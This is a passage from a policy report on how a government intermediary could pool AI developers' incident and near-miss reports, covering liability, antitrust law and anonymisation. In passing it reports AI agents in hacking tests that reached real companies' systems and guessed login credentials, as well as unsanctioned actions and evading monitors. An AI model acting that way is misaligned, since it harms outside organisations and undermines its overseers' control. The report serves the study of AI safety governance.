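State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws and don't have to follow the recommendation. The task force also can't stop a water company from suing a developer for damage, or prevent a judge from ordering the developer to hand over its report. Only Congress could provide general federal protection against state enforcement and private claims.

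The administration has separately asked Congress to replace many state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Lowenstein's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do*. The Attorney General's litigation task force can also challenge state laws in court, but it would have to win those cases.

*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) describes another White House proposal, which recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. This would do little to shield developers from liability for control incidents, because such an incident may not involve unlawful use by a third party.

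### Shielding reports without excusing harm

Critics worry that leniency will let companies avoid paying for harm to people who never agreed to take part in their tests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, makes a related objection in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, which opposes a Senate proposal to limit technology companies' liability and states' power to act against them while AI is creating new threats to data security.

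The worry about waiving liability is strongest for incidents that have already caused harm. A hospital that loses its records needs compensation whether or not other developers learn from the attack. Fear of being sued also gives a developer a reason to check its internet connections before a test. If a prompt report removed all liability, some companies might spend less on prevention.

Supporters of immunity can reply that it doesn't have to cover everything. An AI scheme could copy aviation's exclusions for crimes, deliberate acts and accidents, and could require the developer to warn affected outsiders and fix the fault before receiving any protection. Near misses would then get the most generous treatment, since protecting the developer would not leave a victim uncompensated.

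The engineer's warning shows how hard it would be to decide which conduct to exclude from protection. An exclusion for reckless conduct might apply to a developer that knew about an open connection and went ahead anyway. The developer's lawyers would then want to leave the warning out of the report, but other developers may need to know that someone spotted the danger and nobody acted.

Protecting the report instead of the conduct would reduce this problem. Regulators and plaintiffs could not use the developer's admission against it, but could still prove the same facts with logs, emails and witnesses. The developer could describe its mistake fully without gaining immunity for it. Congress would have to enact the protection for it to be secure in state courts. Even then, developers would still fear that a confidential report might show an investigator where to look.

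## Would going through a government body remove the antitrust risk?

A government body would reduce the antitrust risk but not remove it. Antitrust law concerns what competitors learn about each other and what they agree to do. A developer that sends a near-miss report to CAISSI is dealing only with the government and faces little antitrust risk. The risk begins when CAISSI sends findings to that developer's rivals, and it grows if the companies then decide together how to respond.

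Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between separate businesses that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses, so companies' lawyers take even small risks seriously.

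### Reports to the government

A developer that reports its own incident is protected mainly because it has made no agreement with a rival, and without an agreement there is usually no case under Section 1.

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine offers some further protection from antitrust liability. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), trucking companies sued railroads that had campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to joint attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even if the aim is to harm a competitor. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to lobbying officials in the executive branch.

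The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects requests for government action from antitrust liability. If several developers jointly asked CAISI to write a testing standard, the doctrine would probably protect them. A routine incident report doesn't request government action, so a court might not treat it as a petition. The doctrine also doesn't cover what developers say to each other in the process. If they discussed release dates in one of NIST's working groups, an official's presence would not protect the conversation.

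CAISSI itself faces no antitrust risk, because the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) that nobody can sue the federal government under the antitrust laws. Developers don't gain that immunity by dealing with CAISSI, and a private operator such as MITRE doesn't automatically have it either.

### What developers get back

Competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969) concerned 18 makers of cardboard boxes that accounted for about 90 per cent of shipments from the south-eastern United States. On request, the companies told each other the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. Prices were falling, but the Supreme Court ruled the exchanges illegal because they had a stabilising effect on prices and reduced price competition. In *United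 States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court said that such exchanges are not always unlawful, and that their legality depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) is closer to a data pool. An employee accused 14 oil companies of holding down salaries by sharing pay data, which a consultant had collected and combined. A federal appeals court let her case go ahead. It considered current data riskier than old data, detailed figures riskier than broad averages, and private information riskier than public information. Some of the figures covered as few as three companies. The companies had also met to discuss the results, which counted against them.

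The structure of the frontier AI industry raises the antitrust risk because a handful of companies dominate it. The nature of the information is less of a concern. Mondaq compares incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to the technical warnings that companies already share about cyberattacks, and treats model capabilities, training investment and release timing as more competitively sensitive. Applying these tests to what an intermediary might return gives roughly the following results.

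| What developers receive | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A warning to check outsourced tests for open internet connections | Very low | It is technical and reveals nobody's plans |
| The industry's rate of control incidents over the past year | Low | It is old and combined |
| A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | Low | It helps each company to fix its own product |
| Test scores for a named, unreleased model | High | They show rivals how strong a coming product is |
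| Planned release dates or training budgets | Very high | Rivals could use them to coordinate |

An intermediary could lower the antitrust risk of sharing test results by waiting until the model is on sale, or by passing on the test instead of the score. Waiting would leave slower developers less time to prepare their safeguards.

### Using a third party

Companies can't make a harmful information exchange legal by routing it through someone else. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them detailed comparisons of prices, costs and production. The department alleged that processors used the reports to raise prices and limit output. The reports left out companies' names, but according to the complaint, executives could often identify them. Agri Stats also withheld the reports from meat buyers. In 2024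 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case.

An AI pool would have a similar design, with a few large companies contributing data, a third party comparing it and only contributors seeing the results. ASIAS, which pools airlines' safety data, also works this way, but the airlines get back terrain alerts and collision warnings, which are of little use for setting fares. An AI pool would likewise need to exclude information about prices, budgets and product plans, and its staff would have to check each report for such information before sending it out.

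Closed membership creates another risk. If the largest developers kept a start-up out of the pool and it suffered as a result, it could accuse them of using safety to exclude a competitor. A government operator could largely avoid this by publishing entry conditions and admitting any developer that met them.

### Acting on the findings together

Through CAST, airlines and the government use ASIAS findings to choose safety measures together. An AI version of CAST would create more antitrust risk than pooling the data would.

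If CAISSI warns developers about open internet connections and each one closes its own, that is plainly lawful. But if five developers agree that none will release a new agent until all of them have finished the repairs, they have agreed to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* identifies this as the main antitrust problem with the plans for a coordinated slowdown that followed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026. Companies may lawfully respond in the same way if each decides alone, but if all five paused in the same week after a joint meeting, a plaintiff would call that evidence of a secret agreement.

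A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Because of this case, one antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubts that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all.

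Official encouragement wouldn't be enough either. In the 1930s, large oil companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep prices from falling. Federal officials had encouraged efforts to stabilise the market under a recovery law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. The companies argued that officials had known about their programme and approved of it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity, because they had not used the formal procedure Congress had set up for obtaining it.

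If CAISSI or the Super Intelligence Force asked developers to coordinate a pause, the request would have the same weakness. The Justice Department would probably not prosecute companies for doing what the White House had asked, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

### The old conditions for sharing statistics

US agencies once published a safe harbor for surveys that a third party ran for competitors. They wrote it for hospitals and other health providers in the 1990s, but companies in many industries followed it. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices, costs or wages if it met these conditions:

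- A third party managed the survey. A government agency was one of the examples.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published figure, and none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it by weight.
- Nobody who received the results could identify a particular provider's prices or pay.

The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC did so in July. A senior Justice Department official argued that companies could use modern algorithms to work out a competitor's strategy even from old, combined data. An exchange that meets the conditions is still fairly unlikely to be illegal, but companies can no longer count on the agencies not to challenge it.

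CAISI has announced testing agreements with five developers, exactly the old minimum. If one withdrew, figures based on the other four would not qualify.

The 25 per cent limit would be harder to meet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face breach. If CAISSI published an incident rate based on all five developers' runs, the other four would need about 423,000 runs between them to keep Anthropic's share to a quarter. CAISSI could instead average the five companies' separate rates, so that each counted for 20 per cent. That would satisfy the limit, but one unlucky incident at a developer with a few hundred runs could distort the average.

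The three-month delay would be acceptable for an annual benchmark but too long for an urgent warning. Developers learned about the problem with Irregular's tests in late July 2026, and under this condition CAISSI could not have published figures on July's incidents before October. However, the conditions covered statistics about prices, costs and wages, not warnings about an open connection, so an intermediary could send such warnings at once and follow the old conditions only for its statistics.

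### The guidance that is missing

In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions or advances in computing and business strategy, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented.

Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* notes that the guidelines' safe harbor covered only collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the affected market. A pool of the leading AI developers would almost certainly have exceeded that limit, so they lost little when the safe harbor ended. They did lose an official account of how the agencies analyse such arrangements.

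In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the Justice Department named information and data sharing as a possible topic. The agencies appear not to have issued a replacement by mid-November. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Many of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance when it questioned them about AI for its 17 November article. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

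In that cybersecurity guidance, issued in April 2014, the two agencies said antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats, because such information is technical and reveals little about prices or plans. Most reports of incidents and near misses are also technical and reveal little about either.

A Justice Department letter from October 2014 is an even closer precedent. CyberPoint, a security company, planned a platform called TruSTAR where members would report cyber incidents anonymously, compare them with other members' reports and work together on solutions. It asked the department for a business review, a statement of whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department said it did not currently intend to challenge TruSTAR, whose members would share technical information but not prices or other sensitive business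 data.

An AI intermediary could ask for a similar letter. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow when researchers at two companies have just found a danger. The delay matters less for a permanent pool, whose organisers could wait for the letter before opening it. But the letter would state only what the Justice Department intended to do, and it wouldn't bind states or private plaintiffs.

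The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers another partial protection. Companies that register a joint research venture under it get rule-of-reason treatment and pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the Act covers collecting and exchanging research information. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause.

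### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress went further than the 2014 guidance in December 2015. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes without violating federal antitrust law. It also gives them several protections when they share with the government, which Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises:

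- Federal, state and local agencies can't release the information under freedom-of-information laws.
- Companies don't lose trade-secret protection or legal privilege by sharing it.
- Federal agencies can use it only for limited purposes, mainly cybersecurity.

Under the Act, regulators also can't use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, though they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules. Price-fixing, boycotts and exchanging information about future competitive plans remain illegal.

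This is close to the legal protection an AI pool needs, but it covers only some of the material. In the example of the agent that could have reached a water company, a description of the open connection would probably count as a cyber threat indicator. The agent's written reasoning might not count, and the industry's rate of near misses would not. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between developers, but Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the current risks from AI. Most lawyers would probably advise a company not to rely on Felstead's reading.

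The Act is in force under a temporary extension. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived and extended it for short periods, most recently through 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version by early November. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has resisted a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

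The uncertainty already affects the Treasury's Gold Eagle programme, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities using AI. Industry groups told Congress that the administration considers the programme "fundamentally at risk" if the Act lapses. A government department's involvement evidently doesn't provide enough legal protection without a statute.

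### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would give AI developers an antitrust exemption of their own. It would protect companies that share information or help each other in order to reduce any of six risks. Just Security lists them:

- A hostile country (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, copies or weaponises a model in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
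- A model helps someone to make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI poses certain serious risks to critical infrastructure.
- People substantially lose their ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off.
- An AI system improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above.
- Someone could gain unauthorised access to a model, in a way that creates one of the risks above or at the direction of one of the four countries.

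Many control incidents would fit one of these descriptions. An agent that reached a water company's systems could be a risk to critical infrastructure, and one that evaded its monitors could show a loss of oversight. An agent that got into a small online shop's systems would be harder to classify. Developers might therefore hold back minor near misses, although a pool should include those too.

The bill would also protect companies that jointly delay the development or release of a model to reduce a covered risk. They would have to notify the Justice Department first. The department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse, even if the companies had acted in good faith.

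The protection is an affirmative defence, so a company has to prove it qualifies after someone sues. It would need to show that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk, and it would need internal controls to prevent other uses of what it learned. A developer that gave incident data from the pool to its sales team would probably lose the defence. Price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026).

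It isn't certain how the exemption would apply to a government intermediary. In June, Bob Latta, the bill's House sponsor, had proposed similar language that protected exchanges between "non-Federal entities" (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). A court would probably extend such wording to companies that exchange information through CAISSI, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming the center in the exemption.

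The bill has made little visible progress. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee on the day Latta introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action by late August. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill and at one point secured a narrow one.

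### Is antitrust law really what stops developers?

The bill's supporters say fear of antitrust law is one of the main things keeping developers from working together. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say so in private. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that members were cautious even about discussing how to detect foreign companies copying their models, and had not discussed how to counter it. Felstead (2025) reports in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on safety cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, but commercial secrecy would explain it equally well.

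Some of this testimony comes from interested parties. Developers would gain from an exemption, and the Just Security article came from people who had developed their own proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. Their account is still plausible. In 2014 the antitrust agencies themselves found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. Officials have also given AI developers some reason for caution. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief was asked in April 2026 about developers working together against copying. He declined to discuss the case but said his division monitors such matters in AI.

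Opponents reply that most safety cooperation is already legal. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Others suspect the companies' motives. Ferguson has compared combining regulation with an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning it would protect large developers from smaller ones. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) consider the request for an exemption a ruse.

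The companies' behaviour also casts doubt on how much they fear the antitrust risk. Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern, and said on 17 September that none had asked. By then, OpenAI had been discussing AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, but that is a much bigger request than permission to share incident reports.

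Both sides could be right, since a cautious lawyer may forbid something that a court would allow. But nearly all the specific evidence of deterrence concerns joint action against copying or joint delays. None of it shows a developer withholding an incident report or a near miss because of antitrust law. Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment better explains why developers withhold these reports, and an antitrust exemption would address neither. For a pool limited to technical reports, updated guidance and a business review letter would probably be enough. A group that wanted to agree on when to release models would most likely need Congress to pass a law.

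### UK competition law

UK competition law would also treat reports to AISI differently from the findings AISI sends out. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition in the UK. A developer's own report to AISI involves no coordination with a rival. But if AISI passed one company's future plans to another, both companies could be breaking the law even without a formal agreement, because UK law can treat a single exchange of sensitive information as coordination. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

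Companies can defend an agreement that restricts competition by showing that it brings benefits such as technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of those benefits, that the restrictions are indispensable and that enough competition remains. A pool of technical safety data might not restrict competition at all, but if it did, it would have a good chance of meeting this test.

UK ministers can also exclude an agreement from the prohibition by order when there are exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. In 2020 they used this power to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. A similar order could protect developers that share data through AISI, but US law would still apply to the exchange if it affected competition in the United States. The US government has a narrower power, under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, to sponsor voluntary agreements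 between competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 for pandemic medical supplies, but it is unclear whether a pool of AI safety data would qualify.

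## Can data from a handful of developers be made anonymous?

A government institute could anonymize short technical lessons from a pool of five developers, but it would struggle to anonymize incident counts and detailed reports. MITRE has an easier job because 46 airlines contribute to its pool. If it publishes a finding without naming the airline, a reader guessing at random has a 1 in 46 chance of identifying it. With the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISSI, the chance would be 1 in 5.

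Readers can usually do better than chance at guessing which AI developer a report came from, because each developer builds its own models and specialists know how they differ. In aviation, even a detailed report may fit several airlines, because they fly the same type of aircraft into the same airport.

Anonymity also depends on whether readers know who is in the data. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) treats this knowledge as a separate risk, because someone who knows that a business took part may look for it in the results. Most surveys leave some doubt about who took part because they cover only a small sample, but readers would know who was in a pool of all the leading developers.

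### The subtraction problem

Suppose companies A to E had 12, 7, 4, 2 and 1 control incidents last year, and an intermediary publishes only the total, 26. Company B subtracts its own 7 and learns that the other four had 19 between them. Publishing the average wouldn't help, because anyone can multiply 5.2 by five. An airline can do the same subtraction with ASIAS figures, but it learns only the combined figure for 45 others.

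Statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to decide whether a total like this is safe to publish. They subtract the two largest contributions from the total, and if the remainder is less than p per cent of the largest contribution, the total is unsafe. With p at 10, a total T is safe if T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.1 × x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest counts.

*Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a US government manual on statistical confidentiality, explains the reasoning behind the rule. The second-largest contributor can estimate the largest one's figure most accurately, because it can subtract the most from the total. After B subtracts its own 7 incidents, its only uncertainty about A comes from C, D and E, which had 7 between them. The rule assumes B can estimate their combined count only to within 100 per cent, which means anywhere from 0 to 14. B can therefore place A's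 count only somewhere between 5 and 19.

The result is very different if the five companies had 12, 1, 0, 0 and 0 incidents.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at A, B, C, D and E | 12, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 12, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Published total | 26 | 13 |
| Total after B subtracts its own count | 19 | 12 |
| Remainder without the two largest | 7 | 0 |
| Minimum remainder with p at 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
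| Safe to publish? | Yes | No |

In the second set, B finds that the other four companies had 12 incidents. If B also knows that C, D and E had none, perhaps because they have said so publicly, it knows that A had all 12. Even an outsider learns that no company had more than 13.

Company A can subtract its own incidents from the pooled total and learn that it had 12 of the 13, which could persuade it to change how it runs its tests. The most useful benchmark for A therefore comes from the same subtraction that exposes it to its rivals.

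Rare events will often produce lopsided counts like these. In AISI's July test, for example, two of the seven models accounted for all 19 unsanctioned actions. If each model had belonged to a different company, the total would have failed the rule.

### Why a safe total may not stay safe

The first set passes only if rivals know little about each other. A stricter version, the pq rule, accounts for what they already know. If B could estimate the combined count of C, D and E to within 17 per cent, it could work out A's count to within about 10 per cent. A more accurate estimate would make the total unsafe. Each developer that publishes its own incidents makes the other developers' counts easier to work out.

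Companies can also share their counts with each other. If B, C and D did so, they could subtract their counts from the total and get a number only one incident above A's figure, because E had a single incident. The total would then fail to conceal A's figure. The Frontier Model Forum already gives several large developers a place to exchange safety information.

Developers would also want separate figures for each type of incident, and many of those figures would come from only one or two companies. An intermediary could withhold figures that might reveal a company's data, but readers can recover a single missing figure by subtracting the others from the total, so it would have to withhold some harmless figures as well. Even that can fail. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* gives an example in which every row and column with a sensitive figure has at least two figures withheld, and a reader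 can still calculate one of the withheld figures exactly.

The manual also advises agencies to keep the value of p secret. If readers know that an agency protects each hidden figure to within 20 per cent, and they calculate that a figure lies between 80 and 120, they can conclude that it is 100. This secrecy would be awkward for an AI pool, because developers would probably want to know exactly how the pool would protect their data before they joined.

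Many agencies also require a minimum number of contributors. Some US agencies use three and others five, while a 1947 UK law forbids official business statistics from revealing the number of returns if it is below five. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) unambiguously finds only that more observations reduce the risk of disclosure and that higher minimums make the results less useful. For a pool of five developers, any minimum above five would rule out every figure.

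### Adding random noise

With differential privacy, the institute adds a random number to the total before publishing it, so that the result would look similar whatever any one company had reported. A privacy parameter, usually written ε, controls how similar. When ε is 1, changing one company's data can make any published result at most about 2.7 times more or less likely.

The noise has to mask the largest difference one company could make to the total. If the institute counts no more than 12 incidents per company, that difference is 12. It can then draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values less likely than small ones. The distribution's scale is 12 divided by the privacy parameter ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 17 when ε is 1.

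That is 65 per cent of a total of 26. The published figure would be less than half the true total about one time in six, and negative about 6 per cent of the time.

With 46 companies and the same average of 5.2 incidents, the total would be 239. One company could still change the total by no more than 12, so the noise would stay the same size, and its standard deviation would be only about 7 per cent of the total. If each of the five developers instead had ten times as many incidents, the institute would need a cap ten times higher, and the standard deviation would still be 65 per cent of the total.

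Lowering the cap to 3 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 4, but the institute would then count only 12 of the 26 incidents. It could instead publish how many developers had encountered a particular fault. Each company can change that number by only 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Other developers could probably tell a widespread fault from one that nobody had encountered, but not whether a fault had affected three companies or four.

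Each additional figure published from the same records also weakens the protection. To publish four such totals under the same overall guarantee, the simplest method adds four times as much noise to each. Differential privacy would therefore suit an occasional headline figure better than the detailed displays that airlines get from ASIAS.

### Reports in words

A written account of an incident is often more useful than a count of incidents, but it is harder to anonymise. ASIAS removes names from crew reports, but an AI incident report can still identify a company through its technical details or timing.

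The tests that Irregular ran for four developers show how easily this could happen. By early August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their cases. Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Suppose CAISI had then sent out an anonymous report about a fourth developer, saying that a model had reached three companies' systems in a test in May, guessed login details and then stopped. Google later confirmed these facts, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

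Readers would have had a good idea that an anonymous report of a fourth case meant Google. Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* pointed out weeks before Google's confirmation. On 6 August the programmer Willison (2026) joked that Google Gemini "really needs to catch up on accidentally cyberattacking other companies". He could have made the joke without knowing anything about Google's case, because three large developers had already been named and Google was an obvious choice.

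CAISI could have left out the month, the number of companies and the model's behaviour. It could have told developers to make sure outsourced hacking tests had no live internet connection and fictional targets didn't share names with real companies. That advice wouldn't reveal who was involved, and it covers the most urgent precautions.

It also leaves out much of what a careful developer would want to know. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the test environment had internet access to give evaluators a realistic picture of what the models could do. If so, the connection was deliberate, and the mistake was that the developers and Irregular understood the test differently. A developer that checked only for accidental connections might miss the same misunderstanding in its own contracts.

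Removing too much identifying detail can also hide a common cause. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, observes that four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, while one faulty test environment reveals more about how companies manage suppliers. If an intermediary removed the testing firm's name from each report before comparing them, its analysts could mistake one problem for four. The analysts need to link the reports before removing the names.

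Some people will recognise an incident however carefully an analyst edits the report. Irregular's staff would know which client the incident came from, and an affected company might recognise the attack on its own systems. An intermediary would need confidentiality agreements with testing firms as well as developers, and it could not expect the victims of an incident to stay quiet.

### What other protections would cost

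An intermediary could combine several other methods, each of which makes the data less useful in some way.

| Method | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before publication | The link between a lesson and a recent test or model release | Other developers may repeat the mistake in the meantime |
| Using broader categories | Which company had an unusual type of incident | Developers may not know which fix they need |
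| Publishing lessons without counts | The totals from which companies could subtract | Developers get no benchmark and can't tell common faults from rare ones |
| Mixing in the institute's own test findings | Whether a lesson came from a company's report or a government test | Readers can't tell what happened in real use from what happened in a test |
| Computing on encrypted data | Each company's figures, even from the operator | Analysts can't easily read reports, check for errors or spot duplicates |

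Lessons without counts would be best for urgent warnings, since they can go out immediately and most developers can act on them without knowing how many others had the problem. Broader categories are not always enough in a small pool. Even if an intermediary merges every category into one total, that total is unsafe to share when the five developers' counts are 12, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

Mixing in test findings works only if the institute also leaves names out of its own results. AISI left them out of its Frontier AI Trends Report, but it named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it reported on its July test. If it kept naming models in its own findings, readers could assume that any lesson without a name came from a company. Leaving out all the names would protect developers, but customers and other governments would lose information they now get.

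Encrypted computation would help most if developers didn't trust the operator. One simple method, secret sharing, would let the five companies add up their incidents without anyone seeing another company's count. Company A could split its 12 into five random-looking numbers, such as 40, −15, 3, −20 and 4, keep one and send one to each of the others. Every company would do the same, add up the numbers it holds and announce the result. The five results would add up to 26, but nobody could work out A's count from any single number. B could still subtract its own 7 from the total and learn that the other four reported 19 between them, so the companies would also need noise or another method.

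California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents at large AI developers without revealing which models were involved, according to CalMatters (2025). The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may cover very few incidents. State officials said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for compulsory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. If only one or two incidents qualify, omitting the model's name will do little to hide a case that newspapers have already covered.

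### Does anonymity matter once an incident is public?

Anonymity matters little for most incidents that harm outsiders. GovAI notes that the public learned about recent incidents of this kind from AI companies, breached companies, government evaluators and independent researchers, so a developer has little control over whether its name comes out. Under the October guidance, developers should also notify affected organisations and inform the public. A promise of permanent anonymity in these cases would be hard to keep.

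Anonymizing incidents that companies have already announced can also lead readers to count them twice. If four companies each announced an incident and an intermediary then reported the same four anonymously, readers might think there had been eight. The intermediary could prevent this by saying that the cases were the same, but that would reveal which companies they came from.

Near misses are different because they usually stay inside the company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails "never gets published". A developer that reports one reveals something it could have kept secret, so it has more reason to want anonymity.

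The proposal he was discussing, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes from an Nvidia-led alliance of more than 120 organisations and would accept confidential reports of incidents and near misses. Such a large group could hide a member's identity better than a pool of five, but only when many members could have had the same problem. A company that uses someone else's agent to sort its email could blend in, but a developer testing an unreleased frontier model would still be one of a handful of possible sources.

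An intermediary can know which developer supplied data and still hide that from the developer's rivals. Wei and Heim distinguish anonymous reports, where only the reporter knows who sent them, from confidential ones, where the recipient knows too. They warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable and make follow-up difficult. When companies fear legal or competitive harm, Wei and Heim suggest removing identifying information before sharing a report more widely.

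### Would named sharing work better?

Developers might learn more from detailed incident reports if the reports named the company involved. A recipient could then ask that company's engineers what they had already tried, and judge whether its own safeguards had the same weakness. With an anonymous report, the recipient would have to guess or send every question through the intermediary.

Aviation combines both approaches. ASIAS benchmarks hide which airline supplied the data, but a safety manager who describes a problem at an InfoShare meeting can hardly hide which airline they work for, and others there can ask them questions. AI companies have shown some interest in open exchange. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has backed calls for developers to share data and agree on reporting standards, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*.

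Named sharing would reduce public embarrassment but not embarrassment in front of competitors, who might use a report to win customers or recruit staff. It would also create more copies that could leak or end up in a lawsuit, and raise the antitrust risk if a report covered an unreleased model. A small group might accept these risks for an incident that is already public, but probably not for an embarrassing near miss.

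Developers could therefore choose for each report whether to identify themselves to other developers. The intermediary would always know the source and could send out a short lesson at once without naming it. If another developer wanted more detail, the intermediary could ask the source to talk to them. Google might well have refused in early August and agreed after 18 September, when it no longer had a secret to protect.

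## Does the intermediary need power to compel reports?

An intermediary can work without the power to compel reports, as long as another body can compel them for serious incidents. If reporting is voluntary, a developer that fears embarrassment can stay silent, and its rivals may repeat its mistake. But a developer's lawyers will probably send little more than the law demands if reporting is compulsory.

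### Candour and coverage

People report their mistakes more fully when the reports can't be used against them. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from discovery in court. They also warn that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave less information for a compulsory report.

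Voluntary schemes can also collect near misses, which most reporting laws leave out. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm, so a law that covered only major harm would have missed nearly all of them.

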